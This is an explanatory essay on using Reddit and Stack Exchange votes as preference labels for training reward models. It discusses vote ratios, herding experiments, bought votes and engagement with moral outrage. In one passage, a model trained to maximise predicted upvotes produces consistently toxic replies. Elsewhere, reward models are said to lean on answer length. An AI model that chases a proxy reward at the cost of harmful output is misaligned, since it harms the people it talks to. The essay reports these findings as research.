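An experiment on the cooking community r/AskCulinary changed the minimum score ratio and limited each post to at most five pairs. The model trained on this smaller set did better on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and no worse on the others. Because both settings changed together, the improvement could have come from either.

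Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote gap between paired answers hardly mattered. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by vote gap and trained a model on each group. The model trained on pairs that differed by only one or two votes agreed with chatbot users 63.1% of the time, against 62.5% for pairs that differed by 11 or more. The model trained on large gaps scored higher on RewardBench (85.2% against 79.9%), while the one trained on small gaps scored higher on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%).

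These results conflict less than they seem to. A minimum difference in votes mainly selects busy threads, where 130 votes against 120 is a difference of 10 but a ratio of only 1.1. A minimum ratio selects lopsided results, such as two votes against one, which is a ratio of 2 but a difference of 1. The tests also differed, since Ethayarajh and colleagues tried to predict votes in the same community, and Wang and colleagues tried to predict judgments made elsewhere.

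Instead of discarding close pairs, a developer can ask less of them in training. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, used the loss

max(0, m − (r_good − r_bad))

where r_good and r_bad are again the reward model's numbers and m is the margin by which the better answer should win. They set m to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes. For 130 against 65, the margin is log₁₀(2), or 0.30. For 130 against 120 it is only 0.03. Once the model's numbers are that far apart, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. A close vote therefore teaches the model that the answers are nearly equal, which the usual loss cannot do.

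Askell and colleagues handled close votes by rounding. They gave each Stack Exchange answer the score

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. An answer with a negative vote count got −1. They then picked two answers with different scores and skipped the question if there were none. If the scores in the four-comment thread are upvotes on Stack Exchange, they become 7, 5, 6 and 7. The 9:00 and 15:00 answers now tie, and no pair can set them against each other.

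The other five pairs are eligible, including the two that SHP's timing rule would drop, because the formula doesn't include time. If the questioner had accepted the 9:00 answer, its score would have risen to 8 and it would have beaten the 15:00 answer, whereas SHP's rule labels the 15:00 answer as the better one.

Each doubling of votes raises the logarithmic score by about one point. Any answer with between 90 and 180 upvotes scores 7 after rounding, which removes large but unimportant differences. Rounding helps much less at low counts. One upvote scores 1 and two score 2, so a single reader can still decide which answer is preferred. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 upvotes, so many pairs fall in this low range.

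Acceptance also needs a weight. Under Askell and colleagues' formula, it is worth about as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 60 upvotes ties with an ordinary one that has 120. Wang and colleagues counted acceptance as one extra upvote, so the accepted answer would have 61 and lose. One vote seems too little for a technical question, because the person who accepts the answer had the problem and may have tried the solution. For a moral question, even one vote may be too much, because the questioner has an interest in which answer wins.

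The two answers in a pair come from the same thread, so their scores rarely need scaling across communities. Scaling does matter when a developer sets one cutoff for all communities. A minimum difference of 11 votes would exclude most small communities, while a minimum ratio or a logarithmic score means the same thing in each. Scott and Roberts's *KARMA* similarly avoids a fixed cutoff by comparing a comment's score with that of the comment it answers.

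### Pretraining on votes

Askell and colleagues used votes only in the middle stage of training a reward model, which they call preference model pretraining. They trained the model first on ordinary text, then on millions of pairs built from votes, and finally on a small set of pairs labelled for the task at hand. The middle stage is meant to teach the model to tell better answers from worse ones in general, so that it needs fewer expensive labels afterwards.

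The middle stage used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, each pairing a vandalized page with the "better" version an editor had repaired. Askell and colleagues then trained and tested the models on seven further tasks: choosing between summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't appear to help smaller ones.

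A model trained only to rank Reddit comments by votes did better at first on the later tasks but eventually fell behind a model that had not been trained on votes. To get a lasting benefit, Askell and colleagues also had to train the model to predict the text of the better answer, word by word. They suspect that ranking alone lets a model rely on trivial features such as length.

They found a further improvement in what they call binarization. Suppose the label marks answer A as better than answer B. Ordinary training, which they call ranked, gives A a higher number than B. Binarization replaces this pair with two others:

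- A with the word "GOOD" in front should get a higher number than A with "BAD" in front.
- B with "BAD" in front should get a higher number than B with "GOOD" in front.

The model now learns to attach the right word to each answer separately instead of comparing A with B. On average across the later tasks, pretraining on these binary pairs beat pretraining on ranked pairs by about 5 percentage points when the last stage had 500 labelled pairs, and by about 2 points when it had 5,000.

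Askell and colleagues hadn't all expected this result. They think ranked training teaches the model a detailed order of preference, from the best Reddit comment to the worst, and that the final task may need a very different order. If so, the model has to unlearn the first order before it can learn the second, and it would have less to unlearn if it had been trained only on a rough division into good and bad.

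They tested the explanation with 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. Some models first learned a scrambled version of the order, and others learned only which symbols belonged in the top half. All then learned the original order. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the models needed, and with enough scrambling they did worse than a model with no pretraining. Learning the two halves was about as useful as learning a moderately scrambled order. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the experiment can't show how far Reddit's order of preference is from the one a developer wants.

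Binarization also makes the label harsher, because it marks an answer as "bad" whenever the other answer in its pair had more votes. In the symbol experiment, "bad" meant the bottom half of the whole order. If the angry reply about the expenses wins its pair, binarization teaches the model that the careful reply, which ten of eleven voters liked, is bad. Later training on better labels can correct this, but the error remains if the developer skips that last stage.

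### From Llama 2 to current practice

Vote-based pairs have also been used to train well-known chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open model of that name, lists 2,919,326 comparisons for training reward models. Stack Exchange supplied 1,038,480 of these and SHP supplied 74,882, together about 38% of the total. Meta's own annotators supplied nearly half.

Votes had less influence on the finished model than that share suggests. Meta's developers first used the public datasets as a stopgap while their annotators were still working. They trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from Meta's safety data and the public datasets. They kept the public data because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

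Votes can also serve as a reward without any pairs. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 on 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for a comment with a positive vote total and 0 for one with a negative total. A comment that one person liked therefore gets the same reward as one that thousands liked. A second model scored the trained model's replies by predicting whether readers would upvote them. The replies averaged 9.83 out of 10, compared with 4.87 for a model that only learned to imitate the comments.

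The replies were also unpleasant. An automatic filter scored harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10. These replies averaged −5.00, with no measurable variation, while those of the model that imitated Reddit averaged −3.51. Snell and colleagues also trained a model only to avoid toxicity, and its replies averaged 9.07 on predicted upvotes. Toxic language was therefore not necessary to earn predicted upvotes, but the upvote reward gave the model no reason to avoid it.

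Since 2025, Wang and colleagues' project has been the largest published one of this kind. It extended preference model pretraining to about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. With more training, the models got better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, and the largest also improved steadily on questions with checkable answers. The models did not get steadily better at predicting which answer people or an AI judge would prefer on open-ended questions.

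Length explains part of this. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get more votes. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Further training narrowed the gap by raising the second figure. Many of the people and AI judges in the open-ended tests seem to prefer long answers, so a model that relies less on length can lose points there.

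Wang and colleagues also used the vote-trained model as the starting point for a reward model, which they then trained on other labels and used to train a chatbot at Alibaba. The chatbot scored 64.5 on the company's coding test and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 when the reward model had not learned from votes.

For most other purposes, developers now get their labels from sources other than votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard process in which models write several answers to each prompt, and people or another model compare them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists annotators, experts, AI feedback and automatic checks as possible sources of labels, and doesn't mention votes. According to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), preference labels often come from AI judges. In mathematics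 and coding, as Wang and colleagues point out, a program can check the answer, so developers have little need to know which one people liked.

SHP is still used, mainly in research. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models on pairs from four of its communities, including r/askphilosophy. It scored the results with SteamSHP, a reward model that Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained partly on SHP. A high score shows that a model writes answers SteamSHP predicts Reddit users will upvote, which is weak evidence that the answers are good.

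### More upvoted and more helpful

The best argument for vote labels used to be cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says a human comparison costs $2 to $5. At that price, having people label SHP's pairs would cost between about $770,000 and $1.9 million, and Wang and colleagues' 15 million pairs between $30 million and $75 million. The same guide says AI judges cost a tenth as much and agree with people 85–90% of the time, so votes save much less money than they did in 2021.

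Upvoted answers have two other advantages. People wrote them, often from experience, so they contain knowledge and styles that a chatbot might not produce. Many people can also vote on an answer, while a paid comparison usually uses about three annotators. The voters may include someone who has had the same problem and knows that the obvious solution fails.

The crowd may be small, though, because a comment can enter SHP with a score of 2, which may represent one voter. Voters also don't compare the two answers as an annotator does. Some may have read only one of them, and the label comes from subtracting one group's reactions from another's. Herding also makes their judgments less independent. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the preferred answer is "not necessarily the more factual one".

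Tests against other judges give mixed results. SteamSHP-XL, the larger version of that reward model, reached 75.7% accuracy on SHP. When Meta's developers tested it on their annotators' choices between chatbot answers, it agreed with them 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 agreed with them 58.6% of the time and Meta's own helpfulness model 63.2%, so these choices were hard to predict in general, but skill at predicting Reddit votes still carried over poorly.

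Rosset and colleagues got a worse result when they trained a small reward model only on Stack Exchange votes and used it to compare AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions. At least three paid annotators had judged each pair of answers. The model agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs of answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, annotators preferred GPT-4's 94% of the time, and the model agreed with the annotators only 28% of the time.

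A score below 50% is worse than chance, so the model had learned something that led it to choose the wrong answer. This may not have been the voters' fault, since the model had seen only human writing, and AI-written answers have a different style. Adding off-topic answers as bad examples didn't help, but adding pairs of AI-written answers, one written with access to evidence and one without, raised agreement to 56.5%. The full set of extra training pairs raised it to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. Wang and colleagues' much larger model agreed with chatbot users 62.8% of the time after training on votes alone, so size probably matters as well.

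None of these annotators or chatbot users had to be experts, which matters most in medicine, law and software security. A reader on r/AskDocs may upvote a reassuring answer without being able to tell that it misses a dangerous symptom. A popular answer on r/legaladvice may be wrong in the questioner's state even if it is correct in another. A person may accept code that runs perfectly and never find out that it lets an attacker in.

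Wang and colleagues' tests with known answers come closer to measuring correctness. Their 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 62.1% of the time after training on Stack Exchange votes and 59.4% after training on Reddit votes. Votes therefore carry some information about what is true, but a reward model with this error rate is a poor guide to questions such as what dose of a drug to take. The test questions also covered subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, where voters can often check an answer, so accuracy may be lower in fields where they can't.

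Before using votes from a specialist field, a developer can check them against expert judgment. Specialists would mark the more accurate answer in each of a sample of pairs, without seeing the scores or who wrote the answers. Two hundred pairs are enough to estimate how often the votes agree with the specialists, to within about 7 percentage points. The sample should include pairs in which the more popular answer is also the more confident one, because a lay audience is most likely to be misled in those cases.

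## Separating approval from visibility, imitation and bought votes

Suppose E people see a comment, a share u of them upvote it and a share d downvote it. Its expected net score is roughly

E × (u − d)

Here E is the exposure and u − d is the net approval per viewer, which is what a preference label should reflect. In an invented example, two comments under the same post have these figures:

| | Comment A | Comment B |
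|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 5,000 | 500 |
| Upvotes | 150 (3%) | 45 (9%) |
| Downvotes | 50 (1%) | 5 (1%) |
| Net approval per viewer | 2% | 8% |
| Net score | 100 | 40 |

Comment B's net approval is four times as high, but ten times as many people saw comment A, so A wins by 100 to 40. To tie, B would need a net approval of 20%. Chance can't explain the gap of 60, because if similar audiences voted again, A's score would typically move by about 14 points and B's by about 7. Waiting for more votes would widen the gap, since doubling both audiences gives 200 against 80.

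Requiring a minimum score ratio doesn't prevent this error. The ratio of two scores equals the ratio of their exposures multiplied by the ratio of their net approval rates, which here is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. A filter that requires the winner to have twice the loser's score would therefore keep this pair and label A as better. The share of upvotes gives the right order (75% for A, 90% for B) because exposure cancels out, but a net score alone isn't enough to calculate that share.

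Exposure also depends on earlier votes. Huffman (2021), Reddit's chief executive, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that all content starts at zero and has to earn its visibility, however famous its author. Readers may also see how others have voted and vote differently as a result, so the formula is only rough.

### One planted vote

A comment with many upvotes may attract more because it is good or because earlier votes influence readers. To separate the two, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither.

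The planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted, about 66 did. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. If two equally good comments would each have scored 40, a planted upvote could raise one to 50, and a preference label would then mark it as better. Requiring the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score would exclude this pair.

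Planted downvotes, by contrast, attracted both more downvotes and corrective upvotes, which cancelled out in the long run. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who had studied social influence earlier, suggested to MIT News that this site's users might simply be generous. If the pattern holds on other sites, the effect of false upvotes lasts longer than that of false downvotes.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers followed the same users over time and found little evidence that the planted upvotes worked by drawing in people who would have liked the comment anyway. Planted votes attracted more voting overall, but the proportion of upvotes also changed within groups of users. At least some people therefore judged the same comment differently because of one stranger's apparent opinion.

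Upvotes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the site's "fun" section. Moral arguments probably have most in common with politics and culture. The experiment couldn't explain why topics differed, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to any particular Reddit community.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Averages over thousands of comments don't show how much luck can raise a single comment's score. Measuring that requires running the same contest several times, which is impossible with a real Reddit thread, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did it with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked.

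Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting from zero.

In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid. The list is more like a Reddit thread, but it combines the influence of the counts with that of position, since participants might have trusted the counts or just started at the top.

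Song quality still mattered. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If comments behave similarly, a vote label is most reliable when one answer is much better than the other, and much less reliable when both are decent. A dataset builder sees only one history of each thread and can't tell whether the same comment would have won if the voting had unfolded differently.

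"Quality" in this experiment means only popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. Listeners also couldn't downvote songs, so they had no way to counter an undeserved hit. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it.

### Moral dilemmas and the crowd's opinion

People might resist such influence when judging who behaved badly. Chen, Shin and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Each participant read two dilemmas. For each one, they decided whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence, saw a display about how Reddit users had judged it, and then answered again.

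One group saw the percentages of users who agreed and disagreed with them. Another saw how many users on each side had sounded certain, but not each side's total. A third group saw both displays. A control group chose a topic label for the dilemma instead, and no group saw any arguments.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident.

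| Display | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the crowd divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The two columns have different denominators because a participant who began fully confident couldn't gain confidence. All three displays raised both rates. Seeing how the crowd divided tripled the rate of weakening, mostly among people who learned they were in the minority. Of their judgments, 27.3% weakened, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. One participant wrote that a nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way", while another refused to be swayed by other people's opinions.

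When participants saw both displays, those in the majority weakened 4.0% of the time if their own side sounded at least as certain as the other, and 11.7% if it sounded less certain. For those in the minority, the rates were 18.1% and 20.3%, too close to distinguish. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the table because the researchers randomly assigned the displays but not the level of certainty, which came with each dilemma.

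The experiment makes it risky to treat later votes as independent. If 100 people read a dilemma separately and 70 blame the same person, that is 70 separate opinions. If each can see the running result, some of the later opinions partly repeat the earlier ones. Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of votes. When every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as

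n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a figure invented for illustration, 100 votes are worth about 17 independent votes and 1,000 are worth about 20. Beyond that point, more votes make a label look more secure without adding much evidence.

Chen and colleagues did not measure this correlation, and their participants saw tidy summaries, not live vote counts. On Reddit, a reader usually sees only a net score, which doesn't reveal the split. Reddit voters also read comments in ranked order and rarely have to commit to an opinion beforehand. The researchers chose many closely divided dilemmas, which put more participants in the minority than a typical selection of posts would. The 15.9% figure could therefore overstate or understate the effect on ordinary votes.

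People in the experiment may have been right to change their minds, since learning that most others disagree can be a good reason to reconsider. But even if they were right, a dataset builder who wants many independent judgments ends up with fewer of them. Chen and colleagues measured the crowd's certainty by counting comments instead of votes, partly because votes tend to go to the verdict that is already leading. However, commenters can also read one another's comments.

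### Earlier votes in an AI search tool

An AI system can extend the advantage of comments that votes have already made visible. Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, responds to a question by finding relevant threads and writing a summary that quotes comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (September 2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan examined which comments it selects. They turned posts from 20 advice and support communities into 10,000 questions and asked each one three times, producing 30,000 answers. They then downloaded the source threads, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the selected comments with others in the same thread.

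A comment's score relative to the rest of its thread was the strongest predictor of selection. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 10% chance to about 24%. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical rejected one scored higher than 45%.

Selected comments also appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others, and 92% of them replied directly to the post. Only 0.53% had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. In the thread about the padded expenses, both the higher score and the earlier time would have favoured the angry reply.

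The audit can't prove that the tool reads scores directly, because a comment that answers the question well may both earn votes and suit the tool. The main findings on visibility held up when Goyal and colleagues looked only at direct replies and when they tested how sensitive the results were to unmeasured differences. Whatever the mechanism, the tool gives early and popular comments another audience. Votes would also influence a model trained on answers from such a tool, even if its developer never set a karma threshold.

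Goyal and colleagues also compared the language associated with higher scores with that associated with selection by the tool. Except where noted, the last column below does not account for differences in visibility.

| Feature of the comment | Voters | Reddit Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language | Favoured | Favoured |
| Personal experience | Disfavoured | Disfavoured |
| Positive emotion | Disfavoured | Disfavoured |
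| Negative emotion | Slightly favoured | No clear preference |
| Toxic language | Slightly favoured | No clear preference; disfavoured among equally visible comments |

Votes make toxic comments slightly more visible, which helps them get picked, but the tool is less likely to pick a toxic comment than an equally visible polite one. These effects roughly cancel, so neither is apparent in the overall result. The voters' preference for toxic comments was very small, so it is only weak evidence that hostility earns votes.

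Different measures may explain why the finding on positive emotion seems to conflict with Lu's, in which praise for the person asking went with higher scores. Praise for a worried parent is one specific kind of positive language, while a count of all positive words also includes jokes, thanks and empty encouragement.

Votes only partly explain which comments the tool uses. Score, position and age accounted for 37% of its tendency to pass over personal experience and 51% of its tendency to favor formal language. The rest could come from the tool's design or from something the audit didn't measure. When the tool does use a personal experience, it usually removes the "I". First-person singular words fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers, so a reader may mistake one popular commenter's story for general advice.

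### Bought votes

Some votes are bought from people or programs. Reddit's site rule *Disrupting Communities* forbids manipulating votes with multiple accounts, voting services or automation, but voting services still advertise. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found one selling upvotes for $0.02 each in November. It estimated that about 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post into the upvote range of posts that chatbots quote.

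At that price, buying the 3 karma a link needed for inclusion in WebText would cost at most six cents. Twelve bought votes, costing 24 cents, could raise the careful reply about the expenses from 9 to 21, above the angry reply's 20. These sums assume that the seller delivers and that Reddit doesn't remove the votes.

According to PPC Land, Huffman wrote in June 2026 that Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day. In a July statement quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit gave a similar figure for votes on posts and said it uses large language models to find coordinated patterns that older systems missed. Reddit also asks accounts for verification if it suspects they are automated. Novaknown objects that accounts which raise no suspicion never have to prove that a person runs them.

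The 2 million figure covers only the votes that Reddit caught. Without knowing how many it missed or how many were cast in total, nobody outside the company can estimate what share of the remaining votes is fake. A rise in removals could also reflect better detection rather than more fake votes. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company credited better detection for the growth in the spam it found.

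Marketers have a new reason to buy votes on Reddit, because chatbots often repeat what they find there. Product recommendations are therefore a more obvious target than posts about family quarrels, though political groups might pay to promote a moral argument.

Removing a bought vote doesn't undo its effects. Suppose 20 bought votes push a comment up the page, where another 1,000 people see it and their votes add a net 30 points. Reddit later removes the 20 bought votes, but the 30 genuine points remain. Herding could add more, since Muchnik and colleagues found in an experiment that false upvotes influence real voters.

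Dataset builders have a harder time detecting bought votes than Reddit does, because the site doesn't publish who cast each vote. They can record scores several times and look for a jump soon after posting without a matching rise in replies, or for a sudden drop later, which may mean Reddit revoked votes. Neither pattern proves that votes were bought, since a link from a popular page can bring a burst of real votes, and real readers can turn against a comment. It still makes sense to collect the final scores some weeks after posting, when Reddit has had time to remove more of the fake votes.

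Builders can also examine the accounts that wrote the text. Vijeh tried this in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* with 51,129 comments from six knife communities. For one brand, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most often wrote 31% of its mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with about 8% expected by chance. That looks like paid promotion, but those accounts were 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 communities, about the same as a comparison group. They may belong to careful marketers or to people who like the brand.

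### Checks before using the scores

A timing rule like the Stanford dataset's, which keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, removes the advantage of being posted first. In the example at the start of this section, the rule would drop the pair if comment A was posted first. If A was posted later, just as the thread reached Reddit's front page, the rule would keep the pair and label A as better. The rule also doesn't correct for imitation or bought votes.

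Matching is stricter. A developer could compare only direct replies that appeared within ten minutes of each other and held similar positions on the page over the next few hours. This requires repeated snapshots of the thread, like those Chan and colleagues took of Reddit's r/popular feed. Matching on final position alone would discard the pairs in which readers had a clear preference, because the "top" order puts comments with close scores next to each other. Even with good snapshots, matching discards most of the data, and one comment may still have gained an early lead from a friend's vote.

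Where a site provides view counts, a developer can divide the net score by the number of views. This gives 2% for comment A and 8% for comment B, which reverses the label. The ratio is unreliable for small audiences, since one upvote from five viewers gives 20%. The developer therefore also needs a minimum number of views. View counts may also include readers who never saw the comment because it loaded below the point where they stopped. Those who do scroll down to a late comment may be more patient or more interested than those who read only the first. Dividing by views can't correct for herding, because an early upvote changes how later viewers vote as well as how many there are.

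The last check is to exclude suspicious accounts, such as those that repeat the same wording, promote one brand or have since been suspended. Permitted bots are easier to remove because, as PPC Land reports, Reddit marks them with an "App" label. A minimum account age is weak protection, since marketers can buy old accounts. A strict filter will also remove honest enthusiasts. Excluding an account removes its comments but not its votes. If it upvoted the angry reply about the expenses, that vote still counts toward the reply's score of 20.

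## Testing whether votes favour moral display over careful judgment

Correcting for exposure shows a developer which comments people liked most per viewer, but not why they liked them. In a moral argument, people may have liked moral display more than careful judgment. None of the studies below tests this directly by comparing comments in the same thread at equal exposure. Most measure emotional or condemning language, and few measure anything close to careful judgment. They also count different reactions, and people may retweet, like, reply and upvote for different reasons.

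### Shares on Twitter

The best-known evidence comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about three disputed topics in American politics and checked their words against two existing lists, one of moral words and one of emotional words. Words on both lists, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. The table shows how the expected number of retweets changed with each extra word, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count.

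| Topic | Moral words only | Emotional words only | Moral-emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | No clear change | No clear change | +19% |
| Same-sex marriage | No clear change | +15% | +17% |
| Climate change | +4% | +8% | +24% |

Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with an average of 20% more retweets. This effect multiplies, so a tweet with three such words would get about 1.7 times as many retweets as a similar tweet with none.

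The effect varied by topic and emotion, so it isn't simply a reward for anger. On same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about the subject at the time supported it, many with the hashtag #lovewins. On climate change, tweets with negative words spread more, while positive words made no clear difference. Sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, and disgust had no significant effect on any.

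The tweets seem to have done well when their emotion suited the audience. Moral-emotional language also spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among opponents, by about 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change, but the difference for same-sex marriage was not significant. This pattern fits the worry about moral display better than a general taste for anger would, because display is aimed at an audience whose approval the speaker wants. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a common explanation, which is that people share such language because it reinforces their group identity and catches their attention, and that likes and ranking algorithms amplify both tendencies.

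Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and then tried the method on six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, one about COVID-19 (15% more per word) and one about the Mueller investigation in the United States (28% more per word). Adding the original study's controls removed the COVID-19 effect. In the other four sets, the words either had no significant relationship with sharing or predicted less of it.

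Burton and colleagues then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, which nobody would expect to affect sharing. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six sets, and in five the count was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words. This may be partly because longer tweets contain more of every letter. A significant correlation in a huge set of tweets is weak evidence that the words themselves made people share.

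Some of the six sets were poor tests of the original claim. The one on the 2016 US election contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it couldn't show what separates a popular tweet from an ignored one, and the one on the Women's March had just 3,778 tweets. Larger tests have since supported the correlation. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, registered their plan in advance, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15% per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, which gave 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. (FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives 13%.)

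The correlation therefore seems real, though smaller than the first estimate. But pooling the studies can't remove a bias they share. For example, a shocking event may lead people both to use stronger words and to share more of what they read.

The effect of emotional language on sharing also depends on the topic. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets that mentioned research articles and found about 7.5% more retweets for each positive emotional word, but no significant change for negative ones. A filter based on shares could favour condemnation in a political dataset and enthusiasm in a scientific one.

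Retweeting is also more public than upvoting, because a retweet shows followers what a user supports, while a Reddit upvote is anonymous. If people share moral language partly to show which side they are on, results from Twitter will overstate how much the same language increases upvotes on Reddit.

### Likes and comments on YouTube

In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three reactions to 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels uploaded in 2024. They trained a model to estimate, from a video's title and thumbnail, the probability that it condemned someone's morals. The table compares videos with an estimated probability of one to videos with an estimated probability of zero, so it shows the largest possible difference.

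| Country | Views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +4% | +16% | +73% |
| United States | +94% | +128% | +204% |

Condemnation was the only emotional category associated with more likes and comments in both countries. Praise for others was associated with fewer comments in both, and sympathy for people who were suffering with fewer likes and comments.

Part of the increase in likes comes from the larger audience. Dividing the figures for likes by those for views suggests that condemnation raised likes per view by about 12% in Korea and 17% in the United States. The same calculation suggests that comments per view rose by about 67% and 57%. These estimates are rough because Park and colleagues estimated each outcome separately, but they suggest that condemnation prompts discussion much more than approval. A dataset builder who adds likes and comments would give condemnation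 a larger advantage than one who uses likes alone.

The study is observational, and some of the advantage may come from the news itself. The topics with the most condemnation included Donald Trump's hush-money trial, the political crisis around South Korea's president and a murder case, which might have drawn large audiences under any title. Park and colleagues adjusted for the channel, the video's length, the month and the day of the week, but not for the topic. Their data also contain no dislikes, so a video that divided its audience could appear to have pleased everyone.

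### Engagement and what people say they want

If people say they want more of the posts they react to, engagement is at least a fair record of their considered wishes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown more like it.

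The second set matters because an angry feed might only mean that a user chose to follow angry people. Compared with the recent tweets, the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more emotion and more hostility towards the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked for them. GPT-4's labels of emotion and hostility in the same tweets gave broadly similar results.

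Milli and colleagues also built a third selection from the tweets that participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. People asked to reflect may reject abuse but still choose tweets that favour their own side, which would not help a developer who wants a fair account of the opposing view.

Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies and time spent lingering on a tweet, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds caused the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closer to separating their effects. They asked 715 American users of X, as Twitter is now called, about their personal values, such as tradition, independence or caring for others, and used a language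 model to label the values expressed in posts. For each user, they then calculated the correlation between the ranking of the user's own values and the ranking of values in the posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

The posts of followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15. Users' own reactions varied by type:

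| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values but replied to almost anything, perhaps often to object. X's published code can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The reply figures are uncertain because the researchers recorded only 961 reactions with labelled values, from 149 people, and 6.8% of reactions were replies. But they fit the YouTube results, and both suggest keeping replies out of any count meant to measure approval.

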